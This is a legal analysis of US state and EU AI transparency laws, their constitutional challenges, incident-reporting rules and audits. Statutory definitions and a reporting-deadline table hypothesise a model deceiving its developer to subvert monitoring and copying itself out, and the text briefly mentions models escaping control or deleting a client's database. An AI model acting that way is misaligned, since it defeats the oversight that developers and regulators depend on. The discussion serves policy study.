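- how and why the developer cleaned or modified them, when it collected them and when it first used them
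- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

California's AI training data law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models released since 2022, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. It exempts systems used only for cybersecurity, operating aircraft, or national defence.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in its complaint. Besides this property claim, xAI argued that the law compelled speech. It said that California wanted the disclosures to find data the state considered biased, and so was indirectly trying to change the views expressed in its models' output. xAI also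 doubted that the information would be of any use to consumers.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court for central California, declined to block the law. The Ninth Circuit applies strict scrutiny to a direct duty to publish unless the speech is commercial, and Bernal concluded that this speech probably was. He reasoned that the summaries help people choose between AI models on the market, even though they do not propose a sale. For example, someone who wants a model for medical questions might reasonably want to know whether it was trained on medical data, and Bernal did not consider that information political.

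He also rejected the argument about bias. The language xAI quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. Some customers might use the summaries to avoid models they thought politically slanted, but they are entitled to do so. Nothing in the law suggested a plan to regulate or censor models based on their data. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in the tenure-file case, where a possible indirect effect on scholarship was not enough to show government control.

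Bernal said he might be inclined to find the summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy *Zauderer*. But he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court had seldom used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and AB 2013 was even further from that setting.

Under this harder test, he found it implausible that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he left open the possibility that evidence would later show they were of little use for important decisions, or that the state had demanded more than it needed. Consumer curiosity alone is generally not a substantial state interest. He thought xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not that it would probably win. xAI had also argued that terms such as "dataset" were too vague, but Bernal noted that it used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

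xAI appealed. Its brief called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California replied in July that facts which help consumers choose between models are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Much of the dispute is about how widely to define that category. A supporting brief for California, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), argues that commercial speech includes more than proposals to do business. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually argues for free speech against government, also filed a brief in favour of transparency. As Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes it, the brief argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems,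 and that disclosure laws can break this monopoly and help people decide as consumers and as citizens. The argument about citizens may be less helpful to California than it looks, because the more a disclosure serves general public debate, the less it resembles commercial speech.

A three-judge panel heard the appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

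If California wins, the reasoning will matter more to frontier developers than the result. A ruling that AB 2013 satisfies *Zauderer* would make many factual disclosure laws easier to defend. A ruling that xAI has merely not proved its case yet would not resolve Bernal's doubts. Most of AB 2013's topics are simpler than those in a safety framework. Perhaps the hardest is whether the data include copyrighted material, since an honest answer could help someone suing the developer, but even that concerns what the company has already done.

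### Policies and the reasons for them

Another California transparency law had fared much worse in the Ninth Circuit in 2024. It made social media companies report how they moderated content in categories the state had chosen, including hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalisation. X Corp., Musk's social network, sued, and a lower court let the law stand under *Zauderer*. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the appeals court decided that the reports were noncommercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement.

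The court distinguished a company's policies from its opinions about them. A platform's existing terms of service and moderation rules may be commercial speech, because they describe what users are getting. Its reasons for the rules, and its views on what counts as racism or misinformation, are a different kind of speech. California argued that the law only required transparency about a product. The court replied, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, "transparency into what?" In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided the same year, the court raised a similar objection to a law that made online businesses "opine on and mitigate" risks to children.

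A drug-pricing case is more helpful to governments. Oregon's HB 4005 requires drug manufacturers to disclose information about their pricing strategy. PhRMA, the industry's trade association, challenged the law as compelled speech and as a taking of trade secrets, but the Ninth Circuit rejected both claims in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Judge Carlos Bea agreed that the trade-secret claim failed but dissented on speech, because he thought that explaining a pricing strategy was not commercial speech and that the requirement could not survive strict scrutiny. PhRMA (2026) then asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

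Together, the two decisions suggest that a state can sometimes require a company to explain itself. An explanation of a drug's price is closely tied to a sale, because the price is one of its terms, while an explanation of why a post counts as hate speech is not. Frontier developers' explanations of their safety decisions fall somewhere between the two, because they concern a product but also involve opinions about how much danger the public should accept.

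### The climate-reporting decision

The Ninth Circuit drew the line between facts and judgments most fully in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on 9 November 2026. The case concerned two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2023. SB 253 requires companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The court estimated that the first law covers about 1,971 companies and the second about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

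SB 253 uses three standard categories of emissions. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as furnaces and lorries. Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its supply chain, from its suppliers' factories to its customers' use of its products. Companies had to report Scopes 1 and 2 by 10 November 2026, the day after the ruling, and Scope 3 from 2027.

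The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued over SB 253 and SB 261 in 2024. The Chamber's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph* (2025) contends in its headings that neither law regulates commercial speech and that both fail strict scrutiny. The district judge, Otis Wright, disagreed and declined to block either law in August 2025. That November, the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 during the appeal but let SB 253 take effect. The appeal panel later left part of SB 253 in place and found the rest, along with all of SB 261, probably unconstitutional.

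The majority allowed Scope 1 and 2 reporting to proceed because it considered the disclosures commercial speech. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that they were standard facts about a company's own operations and mattered to potential investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes her as saying that emissions disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets", because high emissions may mean lower returns. A company did not have to accept blame, attach moral significance to its emissions or endorse California's climate policy.

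The majority then applied intermediate scrutiny. It accepted that California had substantial interests in informing investors and reducing emissions, and it relied on studies in which mandatory reporting of Scope 1 and 2 emissions cut them by about 7% to 8%. It rejected the argument that the state should have made its own estimates or limited the duty to publicly traded companies. But California failed to show that the law was needed to prevent misleading speech. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court saw no evidence that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled anyone. Because the disclosures probably passed intermediate scrutiny anyway, the majority left open whether *Zauderer* applied.

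Scope 3 reporting fared worse because it covers emissions from independent suppliers and customers. The majority thought these emissions were too remote from the reporting company's operations, and from decisions to invest in it, for the disclosures to count as commercial speech. The state's case then failed under strict scrutiny. A company would have to collect figures from its suppliers or estimate them from industry averages, and neither method was accurate enough to justify compulsion when the state could encourage voluntary reports or produce estimates itself. California also had no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

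**SB 261** failed because it required companies to make what the majority saw as subjective judgments on a politically contested subject, within a framework that the state had set. To describe its climate risk, a company had to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. It also had to say how climate change should affect its business model and plans. The majority again found less restrictive alternatives, including direct regulation of emissions.

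This part of the ruling should worry AI legislators, because SB 261 drew on an existing framework. One supporting brief in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* stressed that the legislature had adopted already widely accepted voluntary standards designed by businesses. SB 53 also grew out of voluntary safety frameworks, and after *Sanchez* that origin gives it little protection.

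Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked both laws entirely. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), he thought that information about emissions does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful. The objection has some force, since investors might find almost anything useful, including a chief executive's politics. The majority responded by requiring that the information be factual, concern the company's own operations, and bear on its financial prospects.

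Courts could still block the surviving part of SB 253. The majority sent the case back for the district court to decide whether it can remove the Scope 3 requirement and leave the rest. Crowell & Moring's *Ninth Circuit Declines To Halt CARB’s Scope 1 And 2 Disclosure Requirements* (2026) notes the majority's warning that if the requirement can't be removed, its defect would affect every application of the law. SB 253 says that its valid parts should stand if a court strikes down others, which helps the state. The ruling is also preliminary, and either side could seek review by a larger panel or the Supreme Court.

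### Applying the climate ruling to SB 53

The analysis below, which is not settled law, applies the reasoning in *Sanchez* to everything SB 53 requires a developer to publish and sorts that content into four kinds. It uses AGORA's copy of the act. *Existing practice* is what the company does or has decided to do. *Measured fact* includes test scores and simple records such as dates. A *forecast* is a prediction of what may happen, and a *value judgment* is a view of what is good enough or how much risk is too much.

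| What the developer must publish | Kind of content | Likely result under *Sanchez* |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework (large developers)** | | |
| How it incorporates standards and best practices | Existing practice | Probably survives |
| How it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Existing practice, with a forecast and a value judgment behind it | Uncertain |
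| How it applies mitigations | Existing practice | Probably survives |
| How it reviews risk assessments, and whether mitigations are adequate, before release or extensive internal use | Existing practice; adequacy is a value judgment | Probably survives as a description of procedure |
| How it uses outside assessors | Existing practice | Probably survives |
| How and when it updates the framework | Existing practice | Probably survives |
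| How it secures unreleased model weights | Existing practice | Probably survives, though the link to customers is weaker |
| How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | Existing practice | Probably survives |
| How its internal governance ensures that it carries all this out | Existing practice | Probably survives |
| How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use | Existing practice, about a forecast | Uncertain |
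| Its justification for any material change to the framework | Value judgment, sometimes with facts | At risk |
| **Transparency report (all frontier developers)** | | |
| Website, means of contact, release date, languages, types of output | Measured fact | Almost certainly survives |
| Intended uses and general restrictions on use | Existing practice | Almost certainly survives |
| **Transparency report (large developers only)** | | |
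| Summary of its catastrophic risk assessments | Measured fact, forecast and value judgment | At risk |
| Summary of the results | Measured fact for scores; forecast for conclusions | Scores probably survive; conclusions at risk |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Measured fact | Probably survives |
| Other steps it took under the framework | Existing practice | Probably survives |

Most of the rows describe existing practice, which helps California's legal position. *X Corp.* suggested that a state may require a company to disclose policies it already has, and *Sanchez* allowed factual reports on a company's own operations. A paragraph naming who approves a release, or which outside firm tested the model, is this kind of disclosure.

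But the word "existing" makes the state's position look somewhat stronger than it is. Because SB 53 makes the framework compulsory, a company that had never considered one of the ten matters would have to start. A challenger would compare this with *NetChoice v. Bonta*, where businesses had to form opinions about risks and then act on them. California could answer that the act only requires a company to describe "how" it approaches each matter and doesn't say which approaches are good. A developer that rarely uses outside assessors could presumably say so.

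The thresholds are harder to classify. A developer might promise extra safeguards if a model substantially helps someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The promise describes a company policy, much like a term of service. But to decide what "substantially" means, the company had to predict what such people might do and choose how much extra danger to tolerate. Under *X Corp.*, the state could require the company to disclose the policy but not its opinions about the policy, and this policy already contains some of those opinions.

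The requirement to justify changes to a framework is more open to legal challenge, because the developer must publish its reasons as well as the new text. If it drops a safeguard, it must tell the public why. *X Corp.* treated reasons for policies as different in kind from the policies themselves. The Oregon case gives California some support, because drug companies there must disclose their pricing strategy, but pricing strategy is more closely tied to a sale than a view about catastrophic risk is.

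The risk assessment summaries are the nearest equivalent to SB 261's climate reports. Suppose a developer asks two groups of novices to plan ten steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure. The group with the model completes six steps correctly, and the group without it completes four. These scores are measured facts about the developer's product, and a court could treat them like Scope 1 emissions. The developer makes a forecast if it concludes that the model does not materially increase the risk of an attack, and a value judgment if it adds that the remaining risk is acceptable. A summary with only the scores might be easy to defend in court but of little use to readers, who would want to know whether the developer found a two-step difference alarming.

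*Sanchez* creates another problem for such forecasts. Many AI catastrophes would require an independent person to misuse the model, so a challenger could compare them with Scope 3 emissions, which also depend on other people's conduct. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can test its own model, whereas a company needs its suppliers' figures to report Scope 3 emissions. It also fails for a model that escapes human control, because the danger then comes from the model itself.

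Internal use raises the reverse difficulty, because the developer controls what happens but no customer buys a model kept for the company's own research. The majority's focus on investors may help the state here, since an accident inside the company could be very expensive for its shareholders. Judge Bennett would presumably reject that link.

The difference between facts and judgments matters for research freedom even if no one sues. A laboratory that has to publish a test score can still draw its own conclusion, or none. If a state requires a published conclusion about catastrophic risk, researchers have to investigate the question well enough to answer it. This mildly influences what they study, and many people would consider that the purpose of the law.

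### Whether AI risk is different from climate risk

The best argument for treating SB 53 differently from SB 261 is that its forecasts are much closer to ordinary product warnings. SB 53 requires developers to say how their models might harm the public, whereas SB 261 mostly required companies to say how a changing climate, and other people's reactions to it, might harm the companies themselves. Even the majority in *Sanchez* defended emissions reports by comparing them with product warnings. A customer deciding whether to connect a model to a hospital's computers has an obvious reason to care whether the model evades oversight.

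This argument seems strong for risks that affect customers, but weaker for the most serious ones. Someone who buys a chatbot to write marketing emails may be no more at risk from a biological attack than anyone else. California would have to argue that customers consider a product's danger to strangers when they choose it, or that investors care about the resulting liability. Both claims are plausible, but the challenger could still argue that the act addresses people as citizens rather than as consumers.

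A second difference is that developers can test their models. Under SB 261, a company had to guess at future laws and lawsuits, but a frontier developer can measure whether its model finds software vulnerabilities or follows instructions to deceive a supervisor. The act also lets the developer choose its tests and thresholds, which supports the claim that the developer reports its own findings in its own terms. But the state defines catastrophic risk, and no test measures the probability of such an event. The more a summary estimates that probability instead of reporting test results, the more it resembles a climate-risk report.

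Probably the weakest ground for distinguishing AI safety from climate change is that AI safety does not yet divide people along party lines. AI risk already divides researchers and companies, and the glyphosate decision shows that a scientific dispute can be enough to make a warning controversial. This constitutional defence would also fail as soon as AI safety became more political, which makes it a poor foundation for a permanent law.

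Some months before *Sanchez*, Sokhansanj and Arnold advised legislators to seek facts instead of judgments, tie disclosures to products, and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue. A revised SB 53 could follow this advice by requiring developers to disclose their test methods, scores and release decisions, while leaving any commentary optional. This version would be easier to defend but might be less informative, because a developer could report twenty scores without saying which one worried its staff.

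If a court applied strict scrutiny, California would have a more urgent interest than in the climate case, since preventing mass deaths is about as compelling as a government interest can be. Some of the alternatives that defeated the climate laws are also less realistic for AI. The state can't easily estimate a model's dangers itself without access to the model. The legislature found that voluntary reporting had been inconsistent before it passed SB 53. Direct regulation, which the court suggested for emissions, would limit what developers may build or release, and so would interfere with research more than a duty to publish.

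Evidence to defend SB 53 would be harder to find. For Scopes 1 and 2, California could cite studies that measured a fall in emissions after reporting became mandatory, but nobody can run a comparable study on catastrophes that have not happened. The state might show that publication leads developers to test more thoroughly or correct weak safeguards, but SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. A court that demanded proof as strictly as the *Sanchez* majority did for Scope 3 could find the state's case inadequate, even if the danger were serious.

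Part of the act might survive a loss. If a court blocked only the publication of forecasts, developers might still have to write a framework and follow it, since a duty to take precautions mainly regulates conduct. The ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which are in other appeals circuits. But those states' laws follow California's disclosure requirements so closely that a challenger would bring much the same case there.

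Under SB 53, large developers already send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to a state office instead of publishing them. A challenger would surely cite this as an alternative to public disclosure, and a judge might ask why developers could not send the office their contested forecasts about released models too. California would have to show that officials alone cannot do what customers, investors and outside researchers can do with a public document.

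## Confidential reports to government and trade secrets

If a developer sends information to an official instead of publishing it, competitors do not see it. Confidential reporting therefore answers most of the objection that safety laws destroy trade secrets, but much less of the objection that they compel speech. The frontier safety laws rely on confidentiality mainly for summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models and for reports of incidents, which a government wants to hear about within days.

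### What triggers a report, and when it is due

California, New York and Illinois define a *critical safety incident* in the same words. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury
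- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has come to harm.

A developer in California has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), it has 72 hours to tell an office in the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which makes it harder to delay reporting by prolonging an investigation. Illinois also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief, and its reports go to both the state emergency agency and the attorney general. If an incident poses an imminent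 risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The EU's AI Act instead defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to report such incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives its signatories two days to report a critical-infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. These periods start when the company becomes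 aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough.

Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* calls incident reporting the more prescriptive part of New York's law. The timing rules are prescriptive, but the state forms require very little information, and a company lawyer could probably complete one in an afternoon. The developer gives the date, why the event qualifies, and a short, plain description. The forms in all three states also include a field for whether the incident involved internal use.

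The European code requires much more. Signatories must investigate the causes and effects of an incident, update their report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report includes a root cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed, along with relevant patterns of near misses. Explaining why a frontier model produced a particular output can be a research project. Some of the company's researchers therefore have to work on a question set by the code, at least for a few weeks, although they are free to reach any conclusion.

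### A worked case: the theft of an unreleased model

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large developer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of one of its unreleased models. Nobody knows who the intruder is or what they plan to do.

The developer does not have to report anything in any of the three states, because no one has died or been hurt. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, since it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. Even if the company's security team expects the thief to attack a power station next week, the text of these acts does not require the company to warn anyone.

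In Europe, a company that has signed the code would have to report by 6 March. The code lists the exfiltration of model weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, whether an outsider or the model itself removes them. But under the code's glossary, the AI Act's definitions prevail in any conflict, and the Act requires an incident to lead to one of the listed harms. A company could argue that a theft with no known consequences leads to none of them, or that Article 55 does not apply to a model it has never placed on the market. The code refers to incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which weakens the second argument. A signatory would be wise to report, but a company that has not signed has a reasonable argument for waiting.

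The table shows how the answers change with the facts. All periods run from discovery, reasonable belief or awareness, as each law provides.

| What happens | California | New York and Illinois | EU, for a signatory of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies the weights, with no known use | No report | No report | 5 days |
| The thief uses the model in an attack on a hospital, and a patient dies | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days, or 2 if the attack irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure |
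| The thief directs the model in cyberattacks that cost $2 billion but injure no one | Probably no report | Probably no report | 5 days |
| The model deceives its monitors during ordinary work and copies itself out, materially increasing catastrophic risk | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |

In the $2 billion case, the damage is twice the threshold for a catastrophic risk, but the statutory definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here the thief is overseeing it. A state could argue that the stolen model was "evading the control of its frontier developer", which is also part of the definition, but "evading" more naturally describes something the model does than something a thief does to it. So the states might not hear about the theft, even though they would hear promptly about a model that escaped on its own.

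SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition, which also covers weight theft that results in damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not require the company to report. A cautious developer could tell California about the theft voluntarily. However, the act's exemption from public-records requests covers reports of critical safety incidents, so a report of a theft outside the narrower definition might have to rely on the state's general exemptions. New York could perhaps close the gap without new legislation, because its office has the power to consider additional reporting requirements.

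The European approach seems better for thefts of a frontier model's weights, because officials can do the most about a theft before the thief uses the model. The argument for the narrow definition is that large companies suffer many intrusions, and an emergency office notified of each one might miss the few that matter. But thefts of frontier model weights should be rare, and reporting them puts almost no burden on researchers, since the reports describe the theft and not their work.

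### Confidential reports are still compelled speech

California has already tried to defend a reporting duty by arguing that the reports would stay secret. *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a 2022 law about websites and apps that children are likely to use. Before offering a new service of this kind, a business had to assess in writing how the service might harm children, including whether its design could expose them to harmful content. The business then had to make a timed plan to reduce the risks it found. It had to give the assessment to the attorney general on request but did not have to publish it, and the law kept it confidential.

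NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, sued. The Ninth Circuit held that the assessment requirement was probably unconstitutional and kept it blocked, but sent most of the act back to the district court for closer analysis. California stressed that the public would never see the assessments. The court answered that businesses still had to form and write down opinions they might prefer not to express, and that the state had not explained why secrecy made the First Amendment irrelevant.

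It relied on *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the attorney general the names of their major donors. Those filings were also supposed to be confidential, but the attorney general's office had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of them on its website.

The court's other objection in *NetChoice* was that the law made companies censor for the state. California required each business to decide what might harm a child and then do something about it. A law that defined harmful content and ordered its removal would plainly have triggered strict scrutiny, and the court held this less direct approach to the same standard. It found less restrictive alternatives, such as educating parents and encouraging companies to offer content filters.

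For AI developers, the decision matters little for incident reports but a lot for confidential risk assessments. "An intruder copied our weights on 1 March" is a fact about the company's own operations, like the disclosures the Ninth Circuit allowed in the climate case. The part of an incident report that involves the most opinion is the explanation of why a deceptive model materially increased catastrophic risk. A summary of the risk from internal use involves more prediction and judgment than that. California could not make a requirement to publish such forecasts lawful simply by having developers send them to a state office instead.

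California would have some better arguments than it had in *NetChoice*. SB 53 doesn't require a mitigation plan on the state's terms, and most of the dangers it covers, such as a cyberattack or a model that escapes its controls, are not expression that people want to read. Confidentiality also makes a reporting duty less burdensome, though a judge must still apply the First Amendment. A state could further reduce the First Amendment problem by asking for documents that already exist. The Supreme Court let the EEOC obtain a university's tenure files, which professors had written for their own purposes, whereas the businesses in *NetChoice* had to write something new for the state. An order to hand over existing test logs is therefore probably safer than an order to write an opinion about them.

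### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment requires government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Publication permanently destroys that value, so a law that requires it may take the company's property even though the company keeps its documents. A confidential report usually leaves the value intact, as long as officials keep it confidential.

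The Supreme Court set out the main rule in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to get permission to sell its pesticides. Congress later let the agency publish much of this data and use it when considering competitors' applications. The Court agreed that trade secrets could be property, but whether the government had taken them depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted them:

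- **Before October 1972,** the pesticide statute promised no confidentiality. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy and therefore no claim.
- **From October 1972 to September 1978,** the statute did promise confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- **From October 1978,** Monsanto knew that the agency could publish and reuse the data. If it still chose to submit them in return for a registration, it had accepted the terms.

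Taken alone, the last part would let a government demand almost any secret as a condition of doing business, provided it gave notice. *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) shows a limit. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list each brand's added ingredients in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, ruled for the companies. Judge Juan Torruella's lead opinion reasoned that the companies had guarded their recipes for decades, that publication would destroy the recipes' value, and that the state offered only permission to keep selling a lawful product in return. He also doubted that such detailed lists would do much for public health.

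A state defending an AI disclosure law would compare frontier models with pesticides. It could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court refused to apply *Monsanto* to raisin growers and said that case concerned hazardous substances. A developer would reply that, like the tobacco companies, it sells a lawful product, and that California does it no special favour by allowing the sale. The pesticide comparison fits a model's weapons-related test results better than it fits the training methods that made the model good at writing emails.

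xAI brought a claim of this kind against AB 2013, the California law on training data, alongside its speech claim. It argued that its choice of datasets and the way it cleaned them were trade secrets, and that posting even a summary would help its rivals. The timing gave it an argument under *Monsanto*, because the law was passed in 2024 but covers systems released since 2022. A company that assembled its data in 2023 had no notice that it would have to describe them.

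Judge Bernal nevertheless found in March 2026 that xAI was unlikely to succeed. He accepted that details about a dataset could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had described its secrets too generally. It had not shown, for instance, that it used datasets its competitors lacked or cleaned them in an unusual way. The law requires only a high-level summary, so xAI needed to identify something valuable that a compliant summary would reveal. Because the ruling was preliminary and rested on a lack of proof, a developer with a more specific claim could still succeed, and it could describe its secrets to the judge in a sealed filing. Even then, the usual remedy for a taking is compensation afterwards, so a company that wants to stop publication needs an exceptional case or a different constitutional claim.

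### Redactions and what the public loses

SB 53 avoids most of this problem by letting developers redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted text for five years. New York and Illinois have the same rule. A company that can redact its trade secrets will struggle to argue that the state has taken them. AB 2013 has no comparable clause, which is partly why the property dispute arose over that law.

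The redaction rule does not apply to incident reports, which go to the state and are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may still pass a report to the legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security when doing so. Illinois law uses the same phrase, but under New York law the state's office "may consider" those risks. California's exemption does not bind a federal agency that receives a copy, so a developer would then depend on the separate federal exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information. In the EU, the AI Act requires the AI Office and national authorities to maintain confidentiality.

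The public learns little under these rules. From 1 January 2027, California's office must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form. New York's first such report is due a year later, and Illinois's by the start of 2029. Aggregation works well for hospital infections because there are thousands of them, but there are only a few frontier developers, and they may have one reportable incident a year, or none. A report that counts "one incident involving deception" would give other laboratories almost no help in preventing the next one, while a report with enough technical detail to be useful might identify the company.

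A reader cannot tell whether a redacted test result hides a method for making pathogens or an embarrassing score. SB 53 does not appoint anyone to check. The attorney general could sue over excessive redactions, but would first need a reason to suspect them. Illinois will have a better check from 2028, when outside auditors gain access to the unredacted versions.

Secrecy is easier to defend for incident reports than for risk assessments. The California legislature justified it by saying that publishing an incident report could endanger the public or compromise the response. That is plainly true while a thief is still at large but much less true two years later, and the exemption has no end date.

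### Do reporting duties discourage testing?

A company that must report the dangers it finds may look less hard for them. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a one in ten chance of revealing a serious danger. If the company can fix the problem without reporting it, the test may be well worth running. If it must report the danger, and expects doing so to cost $50 million in delays and lost customers, the expected cost of the test rises by $5 million, and the company might choose not to run it.

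The legal economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analysed this trade-off in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In their model, mandatory disclosure is better for consumers once a firm has the information, but voluntary disclosure can lead firms to gather more of it, because they can withhold unfavourable findings. Either effect can be larger. Their analysis does not settle the question for AI, where developers also test for their own reasons, such as checking whether a system will embarrass them in front of customers or delete a client's database.

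The drafters of the state laws seem to have considered this problem. A developer doesn't have to report a model that deceives it in a test designed to provoke deception, so it can design such tests freely. But the exemption doesn't cover deception during an ordinary coding test. Nor does it cover deception in daily work inside the company, which only a developer that monitors its models closely would notice. The duty therefore falls most heavily on companies with good monitoring, since a company that keeps no logs will discover fewer incidents to report.

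Among other industries, aviation offers the most encouraging evidence. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report their own mistakes, but many did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports the following year. It removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The system has since received more than two million reports. Denmark went further in 2001 by making reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers and protecting those who reported from punishment. Its air traffic control company received about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Controllers had apparently kept quiet because they feared punishment and publicity, and the duty to report did not deter them.

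Chemical regulation is a closer comparison because the reports come from companies and often concern their own research. Since the late 1970s, US law has required chemical companies to tell the EPA promptly when they obtain information suggesting that a substance poses a substantial risk. In 1991 the agency offered capped penalties to companies that searched their files for anything they should have reported, and they sent in more than 10,000 overdue items. The duty had not stopped companies from doing these studies, but it had often failed to make them report the results. The discouragement argument, however, is about studies that companies decided not to start, and nobody can count those.

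There is little evidence from AI itself. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and California's first summary of the incidents it has reviewed is not due until 2027.

The aviation record suggests that protecting those who report matters more than the reporting deadline. The state laws offer weak protection. They keep incident reports from the public but do not promise leniency, and in Illinois the official who receives the report is also the one who can sue. The European Commission has at least said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which compares this to the EU's approach to data breaches. But Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance covers only high-risk AI systems under Article 73, not the separate duty on general-purpose models in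 Article 55.

The other remedy is to make it harder for companies to remain unaware of problems. The European code requires signatories to check police reports, news coverage, research papers and incident databases, and to give outsiders a way to report incidents. The three states also let members of the public file reports. Article 55 goes furthest, because it requires providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A company under that duty cannot lawfully avoid discovering problems by declining to test, but it also loses some freedom to choose how it tests.

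## Audits and inspections

Developers write their own frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, and California and New York don't require anyone outside the company to check them. Illinois will require an outside audit from 2028, and the European Commission can already test models itself. How far either check extends into research depends mostly on what the auditor or the Commission has to decide.

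### Three things an auditor can check

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give each new model a biology test before release, and to add a filter for dangerous questions if the model scores above 60%.

In a *compliance audit*, the auditor checks logs and emails to see whether staff ran the test, recorded the score and switched on the filter. The company chooses the standard, and an auditor who thinks the test is useless must still pass a company that ran it.

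In an *adequacy review*, the company's scientists still do the work, but an outsider judges whether their test and the 60% line are good enough. The reviewer might object that a written test doesn't measure practical laboratory skill, or that the line should be 40%.

In a *model evaluation*, an outside evaluator gets access to the model, chooses the tests and decides whether the model would help someone make a pathogen. The developer's own research becomes one piece of evidence among several.

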